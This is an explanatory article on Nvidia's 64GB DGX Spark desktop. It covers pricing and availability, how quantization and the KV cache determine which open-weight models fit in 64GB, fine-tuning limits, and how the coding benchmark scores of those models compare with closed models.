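# Nvidia's 64GB DGX Spark at $4,999

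## What Nvidia announced and what the machine is

On 2 October 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used in today's large AI systems, announced a new version of the DGX Spark, its small desktop computer for running AI models without a data center. The new version has 64GB of memory, down from 128GB in earlier units, and starts at $4,999. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, called it "otherwise identical". Sales were to begin on 23 October, according to Golberg (2026) in *NVIDIA lance un DGX Spark 64 Go*.

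Acer, ASUS, Dell, Gigabyte, HP and MSI sell the 64GB machines. *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) reported that these companies already made 128GB computers to Nvidia's design, that their 64GB machines are cut-down versions of the same products, and that Dell's costs $4,999. Nvidia has a 128GB unit under its own brand but no 64GB one. It leaves hardware support to the vendor that sold the machine, so a 64GB buyer deals with the manufacturer for everything, including repairs.

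At $4,999, the 64GB DGX Spark costs $1,000 more than the 128GB model did when it first went on sale at $3,999. Memory has since become scarce and expensive, and the 128GB model's price has risen far above $4,999.

### Why run a model on a desk

The DGX Spark is a computer for running open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run on a machine with enough memory. Most people instead use AI models through a website or app, which sends their text to a company's servers in a data center and returns an answer. Many well-known models can only be used this way because their developers don't make them available to download.

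Part of the appeal is privacy. Walker (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, points out that code and files stay on the PC when a local model processes them, and Nvidia made the same argument to programmers when it promoted Qwen3.8-27B, an open coding model. This protection covers only work done entirely on the machine. Many people now run models as agents, which take actions such as editing files or searching the web until they finish a task, and an agent sends data out whenever it looks something up online. Some owners will also occasionally want help from a stronger model. For them, Nvidia's developer guide describes a setup in which a router program keeps email and proprietary data on the local model and sends general reasoning to a cloud model.

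Cloud providers charge developers by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. A local model has no per-token fee, but it does use a little electricity. The DGX Spark's power supply is rated at 240 watts, so even a unit that drew the full amount around the clock would use just under 6 kilowatt-hours a day. Nearly all of the cost is the purchase price, and whether the saved fees ever cover it depends on how heavily the owner uses the machine.

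Agents make heavy use more likely because they can consume tokens for hours, while a person chatting with a model pauses to read and think. Walker gives the example of a desktop that keeps running scheduled tasks while its owner's laptop is travelling. Nvidia's marketing has also shifted toward agents. In October 2025, Nvidia introduced the machine in *DGX Spark Available October 15* as the world's smallest AI supercomputer, but its product page now has the phrase "Your Desktop Agent Computer". Delgado (2026) writes more generally in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* that with open models, users decide which model they run, where and how.

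All of this comes from Nvidia, which sells the hardware. The arguments are reasonable, but they assume that a model small enough to run on the machine can also do the job well enough.

### The chip and its memory

Every DGX Spark contains the GB10, a chip package that combines a 20-core Arm processor for general computing with an Nvidia Blackwell graphics processor for AI arithmetic. The Arm processor has ten fast cores (Cortex-X925) and ten that use less power (Cortex-A725). According to The Decoder's *Early reviews suggest Nvidia may have found another way*, the graphics processor has 6,144 CUDA cores for general-purpose arithmetic and 192 tensor cores, which specialize in multiplying the large grids of numbers that make up AI models.

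The machine's memory arrangement sets it apart from a normal PC. In a PC with a separate graphics card, the processor and the card each have their own memory, and software must copy data from one to the other. A model runs at full speed only if it fits in the card's memory. Arm, which designed the processor cores, contrasts this with the GB10's unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor both read and write directly. The pool is LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also used in phones and laptops. A model can use nearly all of it, but the operating system and other open programs share the same 64GB.

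A machine's memory capacity determines which models it can hold. Its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, strongly affects how fast they run. For each token of a reply, the chip must read all the parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) that the model uses for that token. Nvidia's specification table lists a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second over a 256-bit interface. An interface that wide moves 32 bytes at a time, so the memory makes about 8.5 billion transfers a second. At 273 gigabytes per second, reading all 64GB takes a little under a quarter of a second.

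Nvidia prefers to advertise a different number, "up to 1 petaflop" of AI performance at FP4. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second, and FP4 is a four-bit number format, which can distinguish sixteen values. The figure is a theoretical peak, the rate the chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. It also assumes sparsity, as Notebookcheck notes. With sparsity, half the numbers in the calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip them, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Most models that people download don't have zeros in that pattern, so their peak is about half a petaflop. Even that is a poor guide to how fast the machine generates text, because the arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

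The networking is unusual for a desktop. Besides Wi-Fi 7 and an ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet socket, the DGX Spark has a ConnectX-7, a two-port network card of a kind normally used in servers, with a speed of 200 gigabits per second. Owners can use it to connect several units, up to eight by December 2026, and run one model across them. The card's speed is equivalent to 25 gigabytes per second, roughly an eleventh of the chip's memory bandwidth.

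The machine is 150mm square and 50.5mm high, according to Nvidia's launch announcement. Its power supply can deliver 240 watts, of which the GB10 uses up to 140.

The DGX Spark comes with Nvidia's AI software and runs DGX OS, a version of Ubuntu Linux that matches what the company installs on its other DGX machines. A developer can write and test a program at a desk and then move it to a data center with few changes. The hardware reviewer Geerling, in *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*, thinks much of the product's purpose is to serve people whose code will end up on Nvidia servers costing half a million dollars each. The DGX Spark does not run Windows, but the RTX Spark, a separate Nvidia line with a confusingly similar name, does. Compact RTX Spark desktops went on sale in November 2026, also with up to 128GB of unified memory.

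### How a model takes up memory

A language model is, physically, a very long list of parameters. Training sets their values, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them. People state a model's size in billions of parameters, often shortened to B, so Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion. The memory a model needs follows from two numbers:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

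Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, is an open-weight model for coding and agents with 30 billion parameters. Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter, and at that precision Muse Glimmer's parameters occupy 60GB. A 64GB machine would have only 4GB left for its operating system and the model's record of the text it is working on.

Quantization is the usual way to fit a model into less memory. It stores each parameter in fewer bits by rounding it to a nearby value. At 4 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model needs 15GB. In practice it needs slightly more, because rounding this coarse works well only if each small group of parameters has its own scaling factor, which also takes space. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores one 8-bit factor for every 16 parameters. This raises the average to 4.5 bits per parameter and the model's size to about 17GB. Nvidia's *Sparks Fly*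 (2026) announced the release of an NVFP4 version of Muse Glimmer for the DGX Spark.

Quantization also makes a model faster, because the chip has fewer bytes to read for each token. A mixture-of-experts model reduces the reading too, because it has many groups of parameters, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. For example, DeepSeek v4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the chip reads about 7GB per token, less than half of what Muse Glimmer would require if it used all its parameters every time.

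Using only some of the experts for each token does not reduce the memory the model needs. The next token may need different experts, so all 284 billion parameters must stay in memory, where they take up about 160GB at 4.5 bits each. That is too much even for a 128GB DGX Spark, so Nvidia recommends two of them for this model. The total number of parameters therefore determines whether a mixture-of-experts model fits in memory, while its speed depends much more on the number used per token.

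### What the 64GB version keeps and loses

The 64GB model has the same GB10 as the 128GB model and, Funk reports, the same ConnectX-7 with both ports. Nvidia says its tools for companies managing fleets of 128GB units also work on the 64GB ones.

Halving the memory's capacity doesn't necessarily make it slower. Bandwidth depends on the width of the interface and how fast the memory transfers data, and a manufacturer can fill the same 256-bit interface with chips that each hold half as much. If the machine is "otherwise identical", it reads memory at 273 gigabytes per second, as the 128GB version does, and a model that fits on both should run at about the same speed.

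Buyers of the 64GB version give up the larger models. Nvidia says this version can run models of up to 100 billion parameters. Its product page advertises running models of up to 200 billion parameters and fine-tuning (further training on the owner's data) models of up to 70 billion, but both figures date from when the 128GB version was the only one.

Reports conflict on storage. Kampman's summary and Funk's account imply that only the memory changed, while The Register reported in its headline that the storage had halved too. Nvidia lists a 4TB drive for the 128GB model and "up to 4TB" on its shop page, but its product page has no separate figure for the 64GB version. Buyers can't be sure of getting 4TB unless the manufacturer's listing specifies it. A smaller drive would be more a nuisance than a limitation. It would reduce the number of models an owner can keep on hand, but one terabyte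 would still hold more than fifty at 17GB each.

The manufacturers' machines also differ from Nvidia's in more than memory. Geerling found that Dell's 128GB version has a 280-watt power supply instead of Nvidia's 240-watt one, runs more quietly, and cools the chip better, so it is less likely to slow down from heat. It also has a power light, which Nvidia's lacks. Dell's 64GB model is a version of the same computer and probably shares these features, but another maker's machine might not.

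### From Project DIGITS to the shops

Nvidia first showed the computer in January 2025 at CES, the annual electronics show in Las Vegas. It called the machine Project DIGITS, promised a price of $3,000, and planned to start sales in May. In March the company renamed it DGX Spark and opened reservations, according to a copy of the announcement on TechPowerUp. The new name placed it in the same family as the DGX-1, an AI computer Nvidia introduced nine years before the Spark went on sale.

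Sales began on 15 October 2025 at $3,999, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. This was five months after the planned May launch, and the price was $1,000 more than announced, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15* noted. Buyers could get the machine from Nvidia or from its partners, which sell the same design under other names. The first partner versions included the Acer Veriton GN100, ASUS Ascent GX10, Dell Pro Max with GB10, Gigabyte AI Top Atom, HP ZGX Nano, Lenovo ThinkStation PGX and MSI EdgeXpert. In February 2026 Nvidia made the first of its price increases, which it attributed to memory supply in its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026).

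The 64GB version seems to have kept to its schedule, at least officially. Schilling (2026), in *Bis zu acht Systeme im Verbund*, wrote during launch week that sales would start on Friday, and 23 October was a Friday. There is less evidence that machines reached shops. Two days before the sale date, Clark (2026), in *Nvidia's DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup*, reported that Nvidia's own DGX Spark was very hard to find and that Dell was selling a GB10 computer for $1,000 less. The Dell almost certainly had 128GB, since Nvidia has no 64GB unit to compare with and its partners' were not yet out. A month after the sale date, Nvidia's product page listed the 64GB configuration as available through "participating" manufacturers but named no model that a customer could order. It is unclear which of the six companies had delivered any by then. A 64GB machine can carry the same product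 name as the 128GB one, so shoppers may want to check the memory size before paying.

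## Which models fit in 64GB

A model never gets the whole 64GB, because the operating system and other programs share the same pool. The budget has to cover everything at once:

$$\text{parameters} + \text{KV cache} + \text{workspace} + \text{system and other programs} \le 64\ \text{GB}$$

The KV cache is the model's record of the text so far, and it grows with the text's length. The workspace holds intermediate results of the arithmetic and typically takes up a gigabyte or two when one person is using the model.

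Programs can't use all of the 64GB. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4 W4A16*, JasonW2025's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, lists the 128GB GB10 computer it was tested on as having 121GB of unified memory. The other 7GB presumably goes to firmware and drivers. A 64GB unit would have 57GB left if it lost the same amount, or about 60GB if it lost half as much. Linux, a browser and a code editor might take another 4GB, leaving an estimated 53 to 57GB for the model and its cache. The exact figure matters only for the largest models.

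### How NVFP4 stores a parameter

A model's parameters usually take up the most memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A 27-billion-parameter model therefore takes 54GB at 16 bits, which fills the memory budget by itself, and 15GB in NVFP4.

NVFP4 uses four bits, with one for the sign, two for an exponent and one for a fraction. Four bits give sixteen codes, but two of them mean zero. As Huang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (2026), that leaves fifteen distinct values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. They compare the format to a ruler with only a handful of marks, whose accuracy depends on where someone places it.

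The scaling factor does the laying down. Software takes 16 neighboring parameters, picks one factor $s$ for all of them, divides each parameter by $s$ and stores the nearest of the fifteen values, $x_q$. To use the parameter again, the chip multiplies:

$$x = x_q \times s$$

Suppose the largest of the 16 parameters is 0.12. A factor of 0.02 puts it exactly on the top mark, because 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. The other parameters in the group can then be 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 or 0.12, with either sign, so a parameter of 0.033 becomes 0.03. An unusually large parameter elsewhere in the model doesn't affect this group, because it reduces precision only for the 15 values that share its factor.

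The 8-bit factors bring the average to 4.5 bits per parameter. Each table of parameters also has one 32-bit factor, which adds too little to affect the total.

MXFP4, an earlier 4-bit format, is slightly smaller at 4.25 bits per parameter because it stores one factor for every 32 parameters. But that factor must be a power of two. In the example above, 1/64 is too small because the top mark would reach only 0.094. The next factor, 1/32, spaces the marks more than 1.5 times as far apart as NVFP4 does and puts the top one at 0.19, above every parameter in the group. Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* attributes most of NVFP4's accuracy advantage to its smaller groups and finer factors.

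### Why the downloads are bigger than the formula

Three versions of Qwen3.8-27B in NVFP4 are 27 to 54 percent larger than the roughly 15GB the formula gives. JasonW2025's has about 23.4GB of parameters, kyaky's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* is 23.3GB, and the one FriendliAI hosts is 19.3GB.

Rounding harms some layers more than others, so whoever prepares a compressed model file chooses some layers to leave uncompressed. HivenetQuant's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* keeps 16 bits for the vision encoder, which handles images, for the output layer, and for a small extra part that predicts several tokens ahead.

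The output layer, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, takes 2.5GB at 16 bits, 1.3GB at 8 bits and 0.7GB in NVFP4. Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed the model, lists a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and an internal width of 5,120 numbers, so the layer has 1.27 billion parameters. The version on FriendliAI uses 8 bits for this layer, which cut the file from 20.6GB to 19.3GB. Precision has a larger effect on the size of the 48 layers that use linear attention, a memory-saving design described below. Some parts of these layers, totaling 5.5 billion parameters, take 11GB at 16 bits and about 3.1GB in NVFP4.

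The overhead shrinks in larger models, where the vocabulary is a smaller share of the whole. Nvidia's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-NVFP4*, a compressed version of an 80-billion-parameter model, is 50.8GB, or 5.1 bits per parameter, compared with 45GB by the formula. Nvidia (2026) reported a similar result for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, which needed about 40 percent less memory in NVFP4 than at 8 bits. Storing every parameter at 4.5 bits would have saved 44 percent.

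A model's file size on its download page is a better guide to whether it fits in 64GB than its parameter count. Checking takes a few seconds and is worth doing for the models Nvidia promoted on 1 December, which, according to Delgado, include Nvidia's own Nemotron 4 Super and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini.

### The KV cache

To choose the next token, a language model looks back at all the earlier ones. In each attention layer, the part of the model that does this, every token gets two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps the model judge how relevant that token is to the one it is now working on, and the value carries the information it passes along. Neither changes once the model has computed it, so the software keeps them all instead of recalculating them for every new token. Their total size is:

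$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

The 2 is there because each token has a key and a value. Heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer, and the head size is the length of each list.

Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 of them keep a cache that grows with the length of the text. Each of those 16 has 4 key-value heads of size 256, so each token adds 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 = 32,768 numbers to the cache, or 65,536 bytes at 16 bits per number. The model natively accepts 262,144 tokens, roughly the length of two novels, and Qwen says it can handle up to a million.

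| Length of text | Cache at 16 bits | Cache at 8 bits | Cache in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.5GB | 0.3GB | 0.2GB |
| 32,768 tokens | 2.1GB | 1.1GB | 0.6GB |
| 262,144 tokens | 17.2GB | 8.6GB | 4.8GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 65.5GB | 32.8GB | 18.4GB |

The cache takes little memory in a short conversation. At 262,144 tokens and 16 bits it grows to 17.2GB, which with a 23.4GB model file comes to about 41GB, well within the budget. A million-token cache at 16 bits would exceed the budget on its own, but at 8 bits it would barely fit alongside the 19.3GB version of the model.

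These figures are low for a model of this size because of two design choices. Qwen3.8-27B's 24 attention heads share only 4 sets of keys and values, and its 48 layers with linear attention fold each new token into a fixed-size summary instead of adding to a list. Based on the head sizes Qwen gives, all 48 summaries together take about 0.15GB at 32 bits per number, however long the text is. With ordinary attention in all 64 layers and no sharing, the cache for 262,144 tokens would be 412GB. Buyers comparing two models with the same parameter count should therefore check how many layers keep a full cache, since an older design can run out of memory on a long document that a newer one can handle.

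Storing the cache in fewer bits also saves memory. JasonW2025 and HivenetQuant both set up their versions with an 8-bit cache. Huang and colleagues cite Nvidia's finding that an NVFP4 cache takes as little as about half the space of an 8-bit one and lowers accuracy by less than 1 percent.

Each conversation needs its own cache. An agent that splits a job among four helpers, each working through 65,000 tokens, uses about as much cache as one conversation of 262,144 tokens.

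### Does a 100-billion-parameter model fit?

Nvidia's claim for the 64GB version is that it runs models of up to 100 billion parameters. In NVFP4:

$$100\ \text{billion} \times \frac{4.5}{8} = 56.25\ \text{GB}$$

That leaves less than 8GB for the operating system, the cache, the workspace and everything else. The parameters alone fill the 53 to 57GB that a model can realistically use. Real files are also larger than the formula's estimate. With the same overhead as Nvidia's own 80-billion-parameter file, a 100-billion-parameter model would take 63.5GB.

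A model with 100 billion parameters is too large for the machine to run well in Nvidia's own format. The claim can still be true in a narrow sense, because formats with fewer bits exist. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the same model would need 44GB but would lose more accuracy.

The number looks like half the 200-billion-parameter limit that Nvidia gave for 128GB in its launch announcement, reproduced in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Arrives for World’s AI Developers* (2025). A model of that size needs 112.5GB by the formula and around 127GB with the overhead of the 80-billion-parameter file, so the fit was just as tight. At the CES trade show in January 2026, when every DGX Spark had 128GB, Nvidia spoke of "100-billion-parameter models on DGX Spark", which were a better fit for that memory.

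A more realistic ceiling for 64GB is about 80 billion parameters. The 50.8GB file for a model that size fits and leaves roughly 2 to 6GB for the cache and workspace. This is enough for ordinary conversations and moderately long documents, but a coding agent that reads a large project could run short of memory. Owners can free a few gigabytes by closing other programs or running the machine without a screen and connecting from a laptop.

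A model with 120 billion parameters would need 67.5GB in NVFP4, which is too much for the 64GB machine. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b comes in the slightly smaller MXFP4 format, but 120 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each still take 64GB, and OpenAI left some of the model at higher precision. That model therefore needs the 128GB machine, as does the image generator FLUX.2, which takes 90GB at full precision. If every part of FLUX.2 were in 4-bit NVFP4, it would need only about 25GB.

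The comfortable range is much lower, around 27 to 35 billion parameters, and many recent models are in it. Nvidia's September 2026 roundup of local AI gave the sizes of four language models. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, and Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have 30 billion. The fourth, DeepSeek v4 Flash, needs two 128GB units, so a single 128GB machine can run no more of the four than a 64GB one. That is a small sample, and gpt-oss-120b does need the larger machine, but it suggests that halving the memory rules out fewer models than buyers might expect.

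An owner can also use the spare memory to run models this small at higher precision. At 8 bits, Qwen3.8-27B takes 27GB and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B takes 35GB. Either leaves room for a long cache but runs more slowly than it would at 4 bits.

### Fine-tuning

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Full training usually stores each parameter at 16 bits (2 bytes), plus its gradient, the correction computed from the latest examples (another 2 bytes). The optimizer, the program that applies the corrections, adds a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients, for 12 more bytes. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model would fill 64GB. The system also needs memory, so the practical limit is about 3 billion. Optimizers that store their averages in fewer bits can raise that limit somewhat, but full training of a 27-billion-parameter model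 still would not fit.

Most people who fine-tune at home train an adapter instead. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the original table of parameters $W$ stays frozen and training adjusts two thin tables, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to the original:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A typical large table in Qwen3.8-27B measures 5,120 by 17,408 and has 89 million parameters. An adapter for it made of thin tables 16 numbers wide has 16 × (5,120 + 17,408), or about 360,000 parameters, which is 0.4 percent of the original number. If the same ratio held throughout the model, the whole adapter would have around 110 million parameters and need less than 2GB, even at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen parameters need no gradients or running averages, so they can stay in 4 bits each.

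The rest of the memory is workspace, which is much bigger in training because the machine must keep intermediate results from every layer until it has computed the corrections. Huang and colleagues give an example from LongLive-2.0, a system for generating long videos. One stage of its training held three networks built from a 5-billion-parameter model on each graphics processor, and moving all three to NVFP4 cut peak memory from 70.5GB to 49GB. Three such networks take about 30GB at 16 bits and a little over 8GB in NVFP4, which accounts for the entire saving. The other 40GB or so was mostly workspace for processing long videos. Text needs less workspace, but long training examples increase it too.

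Nvidia advertises that the 128GB machine can fine-tune models of up to 70 billion parameters, but its published guide for models of that size uses LoRA across two units. That makes sense if the frozen model stays at 16 bits, because its parameters then take 140GB, which is too much for one unit but fits easily in the 256GB of a pair.

A single 64GB unit can probably train an adapter on a 4-bit model of 30 to 35 billion parameters with plenty of memory to spare, and perhaps on one of 50 billion with care. A 70-billion-parameter model would take about 44GB in 4 bits, plus 4 or 5GB for the adapter, which leaves so little workspace that only short examples would fit. If the frozen model is kept at 16 bits, the limit is probably around 20 billion parameters.

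### What four bits cost in accuracy

Rounding most of a very large model to fifteen values does surprisingly little damage. Nvidia converted DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, from 8 bits to NVFP4 and found a loss of 1 percent or less across seven tests. Huang and colleagues report that its score fell from 85 to 84 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and rose from 89 to 91 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

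That result is limited reassurance for a DGX Spark owner, whose models are a fraction of the size. Red Hat (2026), the Linux company, tested a range of models in NVFP4 and found that larger models kept their accuracy better. It says the smaller ones "retain the majority" of their 16-bit accuracy, which leaves room for a substantial loss.

*QATFactory* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for mathematical reasoning averaged 52.1 percent on five benchmarks, but 48.1 percent after simple rounding to NVFP4. When NVFP4 was used during the training itself, so that the model could adapt to the rounding, it averaged 50.8 percent, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

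Qwen3.8-27B lies between these extremes, and the evidence for it is thinner. The uploader kyaky compared two NVFP4 versions with the 16-bit original on MMLU-Pro, and both scored higher than the original, with 77.1 and 76.6 percent against 75.4. Rounding doesn't make a model smarter, and the scores match 135, 134 and 132 right answers out of 175. If the test was that short, the differences are noise. *Replay the Curvature* (2026), which compares quantized models with their originals on 15,461 questions, warns that even a test that long can put the quantized model slightly ahead. Still, kyaky's results suggest there was no large drop. The test also included a more sensitive measure, how much each version's probabilities for the next token differ from the original's. By that measure, one version was about a third closer to the original than the other, though their files were almost the same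 size, so the choice of file matters as well as the number of bits.

Developers can also recover much of the accuracy lost to 4-bit rounding before they publish a model. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) describes Nvidia's method, which trains the 4-bit model to reproduce the 16-bit model's predictions. It restored several models to nearly their original accuracy, including the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, which is about the right size for a 64GB machine. OpenAI kept most of gpt-oss-120b's parameters in 4 bits during post-training, so owners can run the model as released without losing accuracy to later rounding.

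Most of these tests use questions with short, checkable answers. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so a small rise in the error rate at each step could matter more than it does in these tests. An owner who suspects this problem with a model of around 30 billion parameters can try the 8-bit version, which fits in 64GB.

The table below uses published file sizes for the 27- and 80-billion-parameter models. The other sizes come from the formula, so actual files will usually be somewhat larger.

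| Parameters | Example | Size in 4 bits | Smallest single unit | Accuracy lost to 4-bit storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Qwen3-8B | 4.5GB | 64GB | 4 points on mathematics with simple rounding (*QATFactory*) |
| 27B | Qwen3.8-27B | 19–23GB | 64GB, including very long texts | No clear loss in a small test (kyaky) |
| 30B | Muse Glimmer, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 17GB | 64GB | Close to none for Nemotron 3 Nano after retraining |
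| 35B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20GB | 64GB | Probably small |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 39GB | 64GB | Probably small |
| 80B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 51GB | 64GB, with limited text length | Probably small |
| 100B | – | 56GB | 128GB in practice | Probably small |
| 120B | gpt-oss-120b | 64GB or more | 128GB | None, since OpenAI released it in 4 bits |
| 200B | – | 113GB | 128GB, barely | Probably 1 to 2 percent or less |
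| 284B | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 160GB | None (two 128GB units) | Probably 1 to 2 percent or less |

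## How capable the models that fit are

A 64GB DGX Spark comfortably runs models with roughly 27 to 35 billion parameters. Nvidia argues that this is enough for many local uses because open models have become more capable while getting smaller, according to 李's *英伟达推出64GB版DGX Spark* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. In August, Nvidia also promised "frontier-quality" coding agents from Qwen3.8-27B, which would make it as good as the best models anywhere. Test results support only the first claim. Models of this size can now do a lot of useful coding, but on hard tasks they fail about twice as often as the best closed models from the same summer.

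### The main models

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August 2026. It accepts text, images and video (van Weelie, 2026, *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*), and its Apache 2.0 license allows free commercial use. It is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Two days earlier, Alibaba had published the weights of the much larger Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

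Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning both came out on 11 August, and each has 30 billion parameters. Muse Glimmer is dense and accepts more than 120,000 tokens at once, about half as many as Qwen3.8-27B does. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a mixture-of-experts model that Nvidia built for speed. Nvidia suggests that owners fine-tune it on their own examples, such as emails in a preferred style or code that follows a team's conventions.

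Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma 4 31B are a little older. The newsletter issue *August 2026.3* (2026) argues that about 30 billion parameters is becoming the default size for open models because it is large enough for real agent work and small enough to run on one machine.

Some newer models are larger but should still fit. Nvidia presented the 74-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Bolt at its Berlin conference in October, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026). It would take about 42GB in NVFP4.

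### A general score

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Qwen3.8-27B scores 52, the highest of any open-weight model under 40 billion parameters, according to OpenZeka's *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark*. Willison (2026) pointed out that this equals the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, and is one point below the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is impressive for a model that fits in half of one DGX Spark's memory, since Nvidia lists GLM-5.2 among the models that can need several connected DGX Sparks.

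Qubrid's *Qwen3.8 27B benchmarks* notes that the model scored 52 at maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets it write the most reasoning before it answers. Willison (2026) tried the model at home and summarized the results in the title *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. Overthinking matters more on a desktop than in a data center. At the 48 tokens per second that OpenZeka measured on a DGX Spark, 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about seven minutes. An owner can lower the reasoning effort, but should then expect somewhat weaker performance.

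### Coding tests

Nvidia promotes coding more than any other use, and coding is easier to test than most kinds of work because a program either passes its checks or doesn't. Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can do jobs such as building a program or configuring a server by typing commands. SWE-bench Pro takes real problems from existing software projects and counts a fix only if the project's tests pass. In NL2Repo-Bench, the agent must write a whole project from a description. DeepSWE, another test of coding agents, separates strong models from weak ones more sharply than the others do.

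The table gives the percentages that Qwen published for the smaller models and that Qwen published for Qwen3.8-Max and its closed competitors.

| Model | Where it runs | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro | NL2Repo-Bench | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 64GB | 51.7 | 51.2 | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64GB | 63.4 | 53.5 | 36.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64GB | 73.0 | 61.7 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
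| Qwen3.8-Max | Too large for eight 128GB units | 86.6 | 67.7 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cloud only | 84.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cloud only | 84.6 | 80.0 | – | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cloud only | 88.8 | 64.6 | – | 73.0 |

The best evidence for Nvidia's argument is how quickly the small models have improved. Qwen3.8-27B has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.6-27B but solves three times as many DeepSWE tasks. It also roughly matches Qwen3.7-Max, the top model of Qwen's previous generation. It scores 61.7 against 60.6 on SWE-bench Pro, 73.0 against 74.5 on Terminal-Bench, and 42.3 against 47.2 on NL2Repo-Bench, and is far ahead on DeepSWE, at 42.2 against 21.6.

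The same table undermines the phrase "frontier-quality". Qwen3.8-27B fails 58 percent of DeepSWE tasks, while Fable 5 fails 30 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 27 percent. On SWE-bench Pro, it scores within three points of GPT-5.6 Sol but 18 points below Fable 5.

Frontier models have also improved since August. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368. Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to reach 337, at the start of September, so every closed model in the table falls below that score. A buyer choosing between a local model and the cloud in December would therefore face a wider gap than the August scores suggest.

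### How far to trust these scores

Qwen ran many of these tests itself, and one score it reports for Claude looks oddly low. On its page for Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro, eight points below Qwen3.8-27B. But on its page for the previous generation, Qwen gave the older Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 57.1. The test doesn't seem to have changed much, since Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.5 on both pages, and Anthropic's newer model probably didn't get worse at fixing software. More likely, the settings or the program that connected Claude to the test lowered its score by several points.

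Published scores may also overstate a model's ability because developers can see public benchmarks and, deliberately or not, train their models on similar problems. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones, but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If Qwen3.8-27B follows this pattern, it will do worse on an owner's code than its published scores suggest. A programmer could get a better estimate by giving it ten bugs from a real project and counting how many it fixes.

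### What the missing 64GB would have bought

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. By Raschka's measure, the leading open model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures describe the very largest open models, which a single DGX Spark can't run even with 128GB of memory. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters and needs far more memory than that. A buyer therefore doesn't lose access to these models by choosing a single 64GB unit over a 128GB one.

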